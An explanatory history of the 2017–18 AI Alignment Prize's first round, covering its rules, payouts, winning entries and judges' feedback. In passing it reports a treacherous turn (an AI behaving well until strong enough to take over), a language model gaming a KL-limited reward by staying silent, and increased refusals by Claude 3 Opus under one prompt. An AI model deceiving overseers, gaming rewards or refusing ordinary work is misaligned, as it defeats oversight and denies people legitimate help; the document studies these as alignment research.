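# The First Round of the AI Alignment Prize (November 2017 to January 2018)

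## How was the prize set up and judged?

The AI Alignment Prize was a contest for new ideas about AI alignment, open to anyone willing to publish their work online. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev announced it on 3 November 2017 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded it and made the final decision on the winners. According to LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, the contest had four rounds, the first of which closed on 31 December 2017.

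AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue goals that fit human goals. The organisers were concerned with future systems smarter than people, which they feared would endanger humanity if they had the wrong goals. *AI alignment topics*, Christiano's list of research questions, which the organisers linked from their announcement, describes the problem slightly differently, as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests".

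Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) argued that AI alignment was a difficult and important problem, that too few people studied it, and that prize money might draw out more and better work. They also wanted to raise the standing of research published on personal blogs, where they thought many of the best ideas appeared. They did not know whether they would receive good entries.

### The organisers and the money

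Christiano finished a PhD in 2017 in learning theory, the mathematics of what machines can learn from data, and then joined the AI company OpenAI to research alignment (Filan, 2021). He led alignment research there until 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Mowshowitz had a mathematics degree, was in the Hall of Fame of the card game Magic: The Gathering, and had run MetaMed, a medical research firm that closed in 2015.

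Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, had already proved a result about how programs might cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of these, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual refusal both look consistent. In fact the two cooperate, and the paper credits Slepnev with the first proof. The proof rests on Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove that a statement would hold if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. The theorem applies here because a proof that both copies cooperate would make them cooperate.

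No organisation backed the prize, and Christiano was already giving money away in a similar way. Christiano (2017), in *Funding for alignment research*, had offered about $120,000 that August for independent researchers, at a usual rate of $10,000 a month, and had said he was open to "other schemes for using money to advance our understanding" of alignment. The prize looks like one of those schemes. His call for applicants contained, word for word, the topics list later linked from the prize announcement, so he seems to have written the list with grants in mind.

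In the call, Christiano also proposed a way to pay for research after the fact. A researcher who had finished a grant could ask him what he would have paid for the work in hindsight, then sell him up to half of the credit at that valuation. In his example, Alice does six months of work for $60,000, he values the output at $300,000, and she sells 30% of it for $90,000, which funds her next six months. He wanted to try this partly to make future prizes more effective. A prize goes further, because the researcher gets nothing in advance and bears all the risk that the judge will not like the result.

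He put up $5,000 for the first round, which was small by the standard of his own grants. It would have paid one researcher for about two weeks at $10,000 a month.

### The rules and the rulings

Entries had to contain novel ideas about AI alignment, be written by the entrant, and first appear online between 3 November and 31 December 2017. They could be any length. Entrants submitted their work by email or by posting a link in the comments under the announcement, before 9pm Pacific time on 31 December. The organisers said they might comment on early entries so that entrants could improve them.

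Mowshowitz and Slepnev planned to divide the $5,000 among one to five winners, with at least $2,500 for first place, at least $1,000 for second and at least $500 for anyone else. They published no scoring scheme. The judging would be subjective, and Christiano would make the final decision. Winners would receive their prizes by 15 January 2018. When a commenter asked whether Mowshowitz and Slepnev were also judges, the answer was that they were both organising and judging, and might bring in others if things went well.

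The prize was open to technical and philosophical work on aligning AI smarter than humans, and to strategic research on the social, economic or political questions around alignment of such AI. The organisers excluded research on the dangers of existing machine learning systems unless it bore on those future systems, though they agreed that it was also understudied. They also excluded general AI research, but accepted alignment ideas that happened to advance AI in general. Christiano's grant criteria had been stricter on that last point, because he wanted work that advanced alignment more than it advanced AI as a whole.

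Christiano's list of topics has 20 items, nearly all of them technical or conceptual and none about politics or economics. They include how to train an AI to give its overseer the information needed to evaluate it, and whether learning systems can come with worst-case guarantees. Christiano wrote in the list that he would naturally favour topics he considered important, and he added in the August call that he would probably fund areas he already understood, because he could evaluate those most easily. Since he had the final say, the contest could easily have rewarded guessing his interests, which might have worried people with other ideas. The organisers did call the list non-exhaustive, and at least one contestant, Caspar Oesterheld, entered work on a topic outside it. He remarked that the list left out decision theory, the study of rules for choosing actions, but he submitted work on it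 anyway and was among the winners.

Most of the finer points came up as questions in the comments. Someone who worked on alignment professionally asked whether it would be better not to enter and to encourage newcomers instead, and an organiser replied that they certainly did not want to exclude experts. Teams could enter, and a person could submit several ideas, preferably together, but could win only once. A paper arguing that alignment was a smaller problem than people thought could qualify, even if its arguments did not help solve it. An organiser also preferred self-contained work, because an entry that relied on many links to its author's earlier writing would be hard to judge unless that writing was already well known.

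The requirement that entries be new was flexible. One commenter who had published a post a few days too early learned that an expanded version would be eligible. Scott Garrabrant, who later won first prize, pointed the judges to his older, less detailed post on the same idea in case they wanted to count only what he had added since November. He had added one more category, names for the categories, further examples, a discussion of mitigation and a better presentation.

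The deadline was also less strict than it appeared. John Maxwell, another eventual winner, asked whether he could keep improving his essay after the deadline. An organiser asked him, in fairness to the other contestants, for a copy frozen at the deadline, and Maxwell left his text alone until the judging was over. Garrabrant disclosed that he had added the outline at the top of his post after the deadline. He still kept his prize, so the freeze was probably closer to a request than a condition of entry.

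### Complaints about the design

The organisers invited criticism. One of them asked in the thread how to get more people to enter, and acknowledged that they were no doubt getting a lot wrong on their first attempt.

One commenter wrote a long reply about what they called activation costs, arguing that writing something new about alignment is hard, and that people who mean to do it forget, or start and do not finish in time. The commenter proposed an easy first step in which anyone who might be interested would sign up, which would commit them slightly and give the organisers a short list of people to remind. The organisers did not adopt this, and the only way to enter was still to send in finished work. They did accept help with publicity. Slepnev asked for the page's traffic figures when someone offered them, and an organiser welcomed an offer to spread the announcement through Facebook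 groups.

The same commenter could not tell what kind of writing the organisers wanted, or therefore whether entering would be a good use of time. The link to Christiano's topics was easy to miss, and the commenter had overlooked it on a first reading. The commenter also wondered what chance anyone else had if professionals were entering. Another user, whpearson, had suggested a partial remedy, which was to pick a varied set of existing articles that would have made the shortlist, so that entries would not all be of one type. The announcement included no such examples.

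This complaint seems to have been right, at least about the form of the work. After the results came out, a reader said they might have tried to submit something if they had realised that a blog post could be a legitimate entry. The announcement had asked only for publicly posted work of any size, which covered blog posts but didn't mention them. The fear of professionals was less justified, since two of the six winners had no affiliation. For the second round, the organisers told new entrants to look at the first round's winners as examples.

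A third criticism was that contestants who wanted to win had reason to wait until the last days of December to post. Entries were public, so posting early gave rivals two months to learn from the work and improve on it, but the field would have gained most from seeing each idea at once. The commenter who raised this wanted Christiano to announce that when one entry built on another in a valuable way, he would also credit the earlier author in his judging.

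The offer of feedback encouraged people to submit early, since only early entrants could use it, and one organiser told a prospective entrant this. An organiser later explained to another entrant, Berick, that an entry sent so close to the deadline had come too late for feedback. But feedback did not help an author whose idea somebody else had improved, and the organisers did not add the proposed credit to the next round's rules. Borrowing probably had little effect on the first round's results, since the winning entries dealt with quite different subjects.

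### What the organisers paid out

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) announced the results on 15 January, the deadline they had set themselves. They received over 40 entries, which they described as "much more than we dared to hope for, in both quantity and quality", and named six winners. Garrabrant received $5,000, equal to the full prize pool they had advertised, and the other five received $2,000 each.

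| | Round one, as announced | Round one, as paid | Round two, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | $5,000 | $15,000 | at least $10,000 |
| Winners | one to five | six | number not fixed |
| First prize | at least $2,500 | $5,000 | at least $5,000 |
| Second prize | at least $1,000 | $2,000 | at least $2,000 |
| Other prizes | at least $500 | $2,000 each | at least $1,000 each |

The rules set only minimum prizes for each place, so they allowed the larger prizes. Naming a sixth winner went beyond the rules, because the announcement had capped the number at five. The organisers also dropped the planned second place and paid everyone below Garrabrant the same. No contestant received less than the rules had promised, and nobody objected in the thread under the results.

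Tripling the pool raised the average prize money per entry from $125 to $375, across 40 entries. But nobody deciding in November whether to write something knew about the extra $10,000, so it cannot have attracted any first-round entries. If it led to new work, it did so later, by showing people that these judges would pay more than they had promised for entries they liked.

The second round opened in the same post and ran until 31 March 2018 under the same rules. Entrants could again submit technical, philosophical and strategic ideas by comment or email. Mowshowitz and colleagues guaranteed a pool of at least $10,000, with at least $5,000 for first place, and said they would increase the pool again if the entries again exceeded their expectations. They still offered comments on early entries, but warned that they might give fewer if too many people entered.

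## Who won the first round, and what did their work say?

Scott Garrabrant won first prize, and Tobias Baumann, Vanessa Kosoy, Caspar Oesterheld, Alex Mennen and John Maxwell won the five smaller prizes. Garrabrant and Kosoy were affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment. Baumann and Oesterheld were at the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to reduce suffering in the long run. Mennen and Maxwell had no affiliation.

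### Garrabrant on Goodhart's law

Garrabrant's "Goodhart Taxonomy", which had sat unfinished in his drafts for months, is about Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy (a measurable stand-in for a goal) stops tracking the goal once people or machines optimise for it. Mowshowitz and colleagues noted that the law was already widely known, and they gave Garrabrant the prize for breaking it down in a new way. He distinguished at least four mechanisms: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Basketball, where height is a proxy for ability, illustrates all of them, and readers supplied several of the examples in the comments.

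Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. Height helps in basketball, but so do other things, so the tallest player is unlikely to be the best. Suppose the proxy U equals the goal V plus noise X, where V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone who picks an option with U = 4 has selected equally for high V and high X, so the expected value of V is only 2. An option with U = 2 would have an expected V of 1, so it still makes sense to pick the largest U available. Garrabrant advised doing that, looking for proxies that correlate more closely with the goal, and lowering one's expectations of the result. A second proxy with independent errors can give a fairer estimate of the option chosen using the first, which is why machine learning researchers set aside data for testing.

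Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with a goal but does not cause it. A coach who noticed that tall players were better and gave the team high-heeled shoes would get taller players with more foot injuries. Garrabrant proposed selecting players who are already tall, or checking that the proxy causes the goal before changing it. He thought people usually avoid this mistake, and he could not think of a good example involving AI.

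Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which anyone observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gave a geometrical version. Suppose U and V are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of, say, 0.8, but only points inside a disc of radius 5 are possible (U² + V² < 25). At U = 2 the expected V is about 1.6, and selecting somewhat harder for U raises V as well. But V must be below 3 at U = 4, and below 1 at U = 4.9. Someone who keeps sampling points and always picks the one with the largest U will end up near U = 5, where V is about zero.

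Garrabrant recommended countering this with regularisation, which penalises a system for straying far from familiar behaviour, and quantilisation, in which a system picks at random from among the better options instead of taking the best one. Both amount to choosing a high value of the proxy, but not so high that the old correlation no longer applies.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents who exploit the proxy. Aspiring basketball professionals lie about their height, and one reader quoted a Stanford player who had told his college's press officer that he wanted to be 7 feet tall and had been listed at that height ever since. More seriously, if designers judge an AI system by how it behaves while it is too weak to take over, a system with other goals has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough.

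Garrabrant had only two suggestions for this problem. The first was to keep the metric secret, which may work on employees but probably not on a superintelligence. The second was to optimise so hard for a very simple proxy, such as getting to Mars as fast as possible, that an adversary has no room to add anything to the plan. But the fastest plan would probably involve acceleration that humans cannot survive, so the passengers would still die, as a result of extremal Goodhart. He stressed that the second suggestion was the best he had, but not a good one.

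Two months after the prize, the post became a ten-page paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), aimed at economic regulation and public policy as well as AI. The paper divided the causal and adversarial mechanisms into subtypes and added mathematical formulations, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes. David Manheim later explained that he and Garrabrant had left out the AI-specific discussion, partly because they found it hard to agree on. Garrabrant and Abram Demski used the four mechanisms again in *Embedded Agency* (2019), where they treated extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the system's behaviour changes sharply and often without warning.

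One reader objected on LessWrong that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law, because an imperfect measure is imperfect before anyone optimises for it and need not get worse at the top of the range. The reader also found the adversarial category too broad. Manheim replied that his later work conceded or addressed these points, and that the 2018 paper had acknowledged that adversarial Goodhart needed more work.

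The first objection seems right about the example with U = 4, since the expected V is half of U everywhere and no relationship collapses. But that depends on the noise being normally distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends critically on how common extreme errors are. When the gap between measure and goal has a long tail, a very high score is more likely to reflect a huge error, and further optimisation can become useless or harmful. Noise alone can therefore make the relationship between measure and goal collapse, so regressional Goodhart is not always as benign as Garrabrant thought.

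Regularisation has also turned out less dependable than it looked. Developers commonly train a language model to earn reward while penalising it for departing from a base model that imitates people. They measure the departure by KL divergence, which is large when the trained model often does things the base model would almost never do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved that this can fail for an advanced agent if the base model is an idealised Bayesian learner. Such a learner cannot be sure what people would do in a new situation, so it assigns some probability to any simple behaviour, including behaviour that the people it imitates would never choose. Once something simple and unprecedented happens, the agent can switch to a strategy that earns nearly maximal reward while adding little KL divergence. More training data reduces the problem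 extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

They also ran an experiment in which a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student replied in a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With total KL divergence limited to 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because silence is easy to predict once it has started. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, chose the untrained model's conversations 88.7% of the time. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently, but the judge still chose the untrained model's conversations 84.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues called the result bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledged that their models were too weak to test the theorem directly. Regularisation may still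 be worth using, but it is only as safe as the model of familiar behaviour it relies on. Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the paper, had shared first prize in the second round with Tom Everitt, according to Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement.

### Baumann on surrogate goals

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann asked how an agent could make threats against it less harmful. In his example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money by threatening to kill her. Alice then makes herself also care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, nobody dies. Preventing the sphere is a surrogate goal, which is deliberately harmless and draws threats away from what Alice really values.

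Baumann had AI systems in mind, because people cannot easily rewrite what they care about. The judges thought it was promising to add failsafes to an AI's utility function, the formal statement of its goals, and were pleased to see this worked out in more detail. Baumann credited Oesterheld with first raising the idea in conversation.

Most of the post is about what could go wrong. The new goal must not distract Alice when nobody is threatening her, so Baumann chose an object that hardly ever occurs. Bob must also believe she has the goal, because he will threaten whatever he thinks she cares about. But once Alice has changed her goals, she has good reason to keep the new one secret, since revealing it invites threats. Baumann suggested that she announce the change beforehand. This might be easier for AI systems if others could inspect or simulate them, or if their designers gave them the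 surrogate goal from the start.

The change should also leave threats as profitable for the threatener as they were before. If they became less profitable, Bob might punish Alice to discourage such tricks, directing the punishment at her original goal. If they became more profitable, she would face more extortion. This is difficult to get right because the cost of making a platinum sphere depends on things like mining technology, which are unrelated to the cost of killing someone.

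Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, had already considered a similar idea and rejected it as unstable, because an agent that really cares about spheres has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate goal, or to delete it. Baumann answered that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals, but admitted that it was not clear how.

In a follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann found a conflict between two of his own conditions. Observers learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does. Ideally, Alice would spend nothing on preventing spheres, but then Bob would have little reason to believe that she minds them. Baumann also pointed out that Bob may know things about his own costs that Alice doesn't, so she might have to make the sphere a slightly more attractive target to be sure he chooses it.

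The idea went untested for more than eight years, until Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build it into language-model agents in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Their surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and gave each one an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. An agent with a working surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often, so the researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared the rates.

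They tried four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of the desired responses;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and responded to the translation in a fresh context;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

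Fine-tuning matched the two rates best. The three-step procedure came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. On 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed behaviour by a little over 5% when the model reasoned step by step, and by more than 10% when it did not. The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard benchmarks, apparently because the model refused more often, but GPT-4 showed no similar drop.

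These models dated from around 2024 and needed some guidance before the experiment could work. Some tended never to give in to threats, while others gave in even to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step procedure yielded results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested only how the target responds, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it, so Baumann's problem of credibility is still open. An agent that minds ordinary threats and threats to the surrogate goal equally also gives the threatener no reason to prefer the harmless kind. As a possible fix, they suggested making the agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats.

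### Kosoy on learning with an advisor

An AI that learns by trial and error may fall into traps, which are mistakes it cannot undo. Theorists often measure such a learner by its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible behaviour. A regret bound is a proven limit on that loss. Most known bounds assume either that the learner can start afresh after each attempt or that its environment contains no traps. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning drops both assumptions by letting the agent hand some choices to an advisor, such as a human operator, and learn from the advisor which actions are safe.

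Kosoy had set out the basic theory in October 2017, just before the entry period, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. The agent keeps several hypotheses about its environment, picks one at random, weighted by probability, and acts on it for a while. If it cannot tell whether an action is safe, it delegates to an advisor. Kosoy proved that the expected number of delegations is small. The advisor only has to avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of choosing a nearly optimal one.

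That is still a lot to require if a catastrophe is already on its way, since any delay by the advisor could be fatal. Kosoy's November post "Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL" required the advisor to be fully reliable only once the danger had passed. In her example, someone must enter a hidden code of n binary digits before a disaster strikes. The advisor can recognise the right code but can only search for it at random, which takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps, so for long codes the disaster almost certainly comes first. The agent has a short list of candidate codes and can check them with the advisor, so it almost certainly succeeds. Kosoy compared this to Christiano's idea of an agent that proposes plans for an overseer to approve. In another post that month, she described an environment where a merely sane advisor was not enough.

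The judges called it obviously important to prove performance bounds "for agents that learn goals from each other". That description fits Kosoy's earlier *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* better, where only the advisor knows the reward. In the later version, the agent observes the reward itself and mainly learns from the advisor how to avoid traps.

One reader asked why anyone should assume that a suitable advisor exists, since the advisor might have to understand much of the AI's reasoning to know which actions were catastrophic. This seems to be the main gap between the theory and a real system. Kosoy presented a paper on the theory at a workshop in 2019, and MIRI's *New paper* (2019) acknowledged that the models still made many unrealistic simplifying assumptions. The proofs covered only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. Cohen and colleagues have since proposed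 a similar approach to fix regularisation, in which a base model asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do, but they did not know how to build such a model efficiently. Kosoy later won first prize in the third round with a research agenda that explained why she was working on these problems.

### Oesterheld, Mennen and Maxwell

Oesterheld's entry was about decision theory. Rival theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box, but only if it expected the player to take just that box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do that usually find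 the million.

In his comment under the announcement by Mowshowitz and Slepnev, Oesterheld asked which decision theory an AI would follow if somebody simply built it in an existing framework, whereas philosophers argue about which theory is right. In his blog post, he concluded that futarchy, a proposed form of government that chooses policies by prediction market, would follow evidential decision theory by default. Traders bet on how things will go if the government adopts a policy, so the price reflects everything that the decision is evidence of, whether or not the decision causes it. His accompanying paper, "Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems", addresses the same question for an agent that acts to win an overseer's approval. This case is more complicated because the overseer also needs some rule for judging how good an action was. The judges found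 his approach new and his results interesting.

Mennen won for two posts. The first was about an agent's legibility, meaning whether other agents can work out what it will do. The judges called this a neat way to think about some problems in decision theory. Legibility matters for programs like FairBot, which cannot cooperate with an opponent it cannot reason about. The second post was about learning the goals of simple agents, such as working out the rules of a game from an agent trained to play it. The judges thought this was potentially a good step towards aligning real systems. Mennen recalled having the idea at a summer programme in 2017, after thinking about how to extract the concepts that an agent had learned to recognise.

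Maxwell's "Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration" was the judges' most reluctant choice. An ontology is the set of concepts that a system uses to describe the world, and the title refers to a machine that generates its own. The judges said they were not fans of the overall proposal, but they found the accompanying philosophical ideas intriguing enough to award a prize for those alone. Slepnev later criticised the design in public.

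## How good were the entries as a whole, and what feedback did they get?

The six winners made up about one in seven of the entrants, and the organisers said little in public about the others. When Mowshowitz and colleagues announced the results, they praised "an incredible amount of work and insight" in the entries as a whole. The number of entries supports their claim about the amount of work, but their judgement of its quality is harder to assess, partly because they were comparing the entries with their own low expectations.

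### What outsiders can see

About twenty entries are visible in the comments under the November announcement, and the rest came by email. Some of the visible ones are formal drafts on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Others are metaphors for the alignment problem or entrants' own frameworks for thinking about it. The rules made such variety likely, since they set no length or format and required no qualifications. One first-round entrant said they only dabbled in the theory of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

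Most of the losing entries probably struck the judges as weaker than Maxwell's essay, which won one of the six prizes even though they disliked its main proposal. The judges had already tripled the prize money and exceeded their own limit of five winners, so they would probably have paid for a seventh entry if they had liked one enough. The organisers could still be sincerely pleased, because a handful of good entries was more than they had counted on.

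One commenter asked for links to all the first-round entries. Slepnev declined, because he thought the prize should not promise to publish every entry when much of its value came from drawing attention only to the winners, though he admitted this was "a bit contentious". One commenter agreed that it was better to show only the best work. Another objected that the organisers could label the winners clearly and list the other entries too, so that readers could decide what to pay attention to and what to develop further.

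The objection seems right for this contest. The rules already required every entry to be online, so a list would only have shown which posts were entries, and a plain list of links would hardly have distracted readers from the six prizewinners. Slepnev's policy did prevent people from getting publicity just by sending something in. But it also means that nobody outside the judging can work out how good the average entry was, or check whether the judges overlooked something. The visible entries may not be typical, since professionals may have preferred to email their work, or beginners may have been shy about posting theirs. One reader wrote that the results looked better than expected, but that reader could judge mainly from the winners.

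Readers' votes on LessWrong would not settle how good the entries were either. Garrabrant submitted four posts to the second round and noticed that their order by votes was the reverse of his ranking by importance. He wondered whether readers reward good explanations of familiar ideas more than new ideas, or whether the pattern was just noise. One reader, who had voted for three of the four, said that the other post gave advice they were not convinced by, and that it was easier to endorse a post that only introduced a concept.

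### Slepnev's warning about black boxes

The best evidence about the typical entry comes from Slepnev's feedback. He sent entrants many emails, and in January 2018 he condensed them into a short post, *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*, which the organisers linked from the results. Some of the exchanges excited him and taught him a lot, but in most of them he made the same point with small variations, which suggests that many entries shared one weakness.

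Slepnev compared alignment research to building a bridge across a river. The near side has building blocks that people understand and know how to use, such as mathematics, physics and computer science. The far side has things like desire, empathy, comprehension and respect. Nobody knows how these work inside, though people imagine they understand them because they know them from everyday life. They would be very useful for building the bridge, but researchers can reach them only by first building it from the near side. For example, a proposal to make an AI safe by giving it empathy leaves out the hard part, which is working out what program would produce empathy.

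One reader replied that most of these things are simple. Desire is wanting something to fulfil a goal, such as a spoon to stir coffee, and empathy is putting yourself in another person's place. On this view, designers mainly need to teach an AI about consequences. A robot that wanted to steal a faster processor from a shop would hold back once it understood that the owner or the police would come after it. But these definitions only help someone who already has the abilities they describe. A programmer would still need to know how a machine could put itself in another's place. And a robot that behaves well because it fears the police has no reason to continue once it is strong enough to ignore them.

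Slepnev also considered a way round the problem. Machine learning can copy behaviour that nobody knows how to program, so perhaps researchers could train a system to imitate human values without understanding them. He thought it would be wrong to bet the future on such an imitation, even if it passed many tests, and named three ideas that show why:

- Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has altered, often very slightly, so that a machine learning system gets them wrong. An imitation of human values might likewise agree with people on every test case and still approve of something terrible.
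- A treacherous turn is the danger Garrabrant also raised, of an AI that behaves well only while it is weak. Tests carried out during that time would find nothing wrong.
- A nonsentient upload is a computer copy of a person's mind that acts just like the person but feels nothing. No test of behaviour could detect what is missing.

Slepnev concluded that people need to understand how the box works inside to be sure their version does the right things for the right reasons. He wrote that Yudkowsky had made the point more eloquently a decade earlier. The reader who selected the post for promotion on the site compared it to a successful replication study, since Slepnev had reached the same conclusion after reading many people's proposals.

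Recent experiments on language models partly support him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training Anthropic's Claude models on situations very similar to a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training them to advise users on ethical dilemmas improved both. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also reported fixes that carried over to an unfamiliar benchmark and to larger models. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warned that people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models improve, because more of the reasoning goes unwritten. Lindsey saw this as a reason to inspect the models' internals directly.

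### Should researchers start from a complete design?

Maxwell, whose winning essay had sketched a design for a safe AI, defended that approach in the comments by comparing it to software development. A team that starts with the parts may build some that are useless in the finished product, while a team that starts with the overall design may rely on parts that nobody can make. Since both are risky, he thought researchers should try both approaches.

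Maxwell gave the example of OpenAI's work on adversarial examples. He suggested asking whether somebody could build a safe AI if that work succeeded. If so, how would they do it, and if not, which other problems would remain? The answers would show how valuable the work was compared with other research. He also thought contests were a good place for complete designs, because academic journals already publish work on the parts.

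For the same reason, Maxwell did not find it very interesting to object that a component was not fully specified, since no component is early in a design. He proposed better objections: that the system would not do what people need even if somebody built it, that a component could not be made secure, or that a component was impossible to build or at least as hard as the whole project. The last two would not necessarily rule out the design. If building a safe AI looks impossible, reducing it to parts that look merely extremely difficult is progress, and it would be especially useful if the parts might become available before AGI does.

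Slepnev answered that software development was a poor metaphor for alignment. It reminded him of Ron Jeffries, a programmer who tried to write a Sudoku solver using a method called extreme programming. Jeffries did not know about backtracking search, in which a program tries a number and undoes it if it leads to a contradiction. According to Slepnev, he blundered around for a few weeks and gave up. Slepnev thought alignment was more like fundamental science, where people come to understand things step by step, and he judged work by whether it advanced his understanding. He said Maxwell's essay took several such steps at the start, but then spent many pages on a software design that taught him nothing about alignment, even after careful reading.

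This is the closest any of the judges came to giving a scoring rule, and it appeared only after the first round was over. Slepnev wondered whether the organisers should tell contestants to advance the frontier of understanding "by one inch", since trying to solve all of alignment at once seemed to lead people in unproductive directions. Garrabrant's winning post fits this advice well, because it refined Goodhart's law without proposing a way to build anything.

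Maxwell was willing to drop the metaphor, but he still argued in his reply that scientists who want a particular breakthrough should periodically think like engineers and work backwards from the goal. Otherwise, he said, their basic research could lead anywhere.

He seems right that a rough design can help people choose what to study, but that doesn't make the design itself a contribution. Maxwell's own test would also rule out many of the proposals Slepnev complained about. If a design has a component labelled "human values" that is as hard to build as it is to align an AI, the design hasn't made the problem any easier.

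### Can a black box come with guarantees?

Another commenter thought that Slepnev was using "black box" both for things science does not yet understand, such as empathy, and for machine learning models whose knowledge people cannot read. The commenter argued that people will almost certainly need such models for subjects beyond their own understanding, perhaps including complex economies and human values. Nobody can guarantee that people could write down and fully understand a theory of human values. But researchers might be able to prove that a learning algorithm will learn the right thing under certain conditions, without inspecting everything it has learned.

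One commenter replied that this was possible but very hard, and that any progress would be welcome. Another agreed with the distinction and made it more concrete. In their view, a proposal explains very little if it only says that an AI will contain a black box representing human preferences, and much more if it says how people will train the AI to model those preferences and gives strong arguments that the training will work. The commenter's example was HCH, an idea of Christiano's in which a person answers a hard question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. On this reading, Slepnev and Yudkowsky objected only to black boxes whose behaviour nobody has good grounds to predict.

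That is more defensible than the position in Slepnev's post, where he asks for an understanding of how the box works inside. It also fits the judges' decisions better. Kosoy won for proving limits on how much a learning agent can lose, and his proofs don't depend on anyone reading what the agent has learned. They do depend on assumptions about the agent's advisor, so they are only as reliable as those assumptions.

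### How the feedback worked in practice

Early entrants could revise their work in response to comments, but some late ones got comments only after the judging, and only because they asked. In the thread under the results, one late entrant asked for feedback for everyone who had not won, to help them improve their entries for the next round. An organiser emailed comments to that entrant but did not offer them to everyone. A second unsuccessful entrant then asked, and also received an email. Another commenter recommended reading the winning entries in detail.

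Slepnev's emails were private, so other entrants could learn from them only through his summary. Public discussion might have made up for this, and one entrant encouraged people to comment on the entries they read, saying that a comment with a different and interesting perspective could be almost more rewarding than money. An organiser sent this entrant more feedback, but advised getting other people's comments too. One reader had wanted to comment more, but usually browsed the site over lunch, and the entries were so long and serious that they seemed to require a solid block of time. Another reader thought the offer of feedback was not a strong incentive, because anything worthwhile on LessWrong would attract comments anyway. That may have been true for regular users, but probably less so for newcomers with long essays.

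Some second-round entrants asked for feedback. One posted a link, hoping it was early enough this time to get comments before the deadline. Another asked for feedback on past, current and future posts, having noticed that people who ask for it are more likely to get it. For the fourth round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) said they would try to give feedback on all early entries, a more manageable promise after a third round with only 12 participants. They also asked each person to submit a single entry, possibly in several parts, instead of a list of entries on different topics.

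## Did the prize produce new research, and why did it end?

When the first-round results came out, a reader asked whether the winners would have written their work anyway. Garrabrant replied in a comment on the announcement by Mowshowitz and colleagues that "Goodhart Taxonomy" had been 20 percent written and that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. He thought writing it had also got him started on publishing, and so led to his later posts. The idea was older than the prize, which seems to have produced a much better explanation of it, and then more posts.

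Another reader had ignored the November announcement, but began putting some effort into alignment after seeing who had won. They were confident that the money was not the reason. They guessed that the prize had motivated them by showing that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs. It may also have helped that they had once argued with one of the winners on LessWrong and thought of that person as an equal.

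Two people planned new work for the second round but didn't finish it in time. One reader meant to write a piece quickly, but the philosophical literature they read for it was no use, and they had nothing ready. David Manheim, Garrabrant's co-author on the Goodhart paper, hoped to finish a sequel but missed the deadline, so he entered the existing paper and a blog post.

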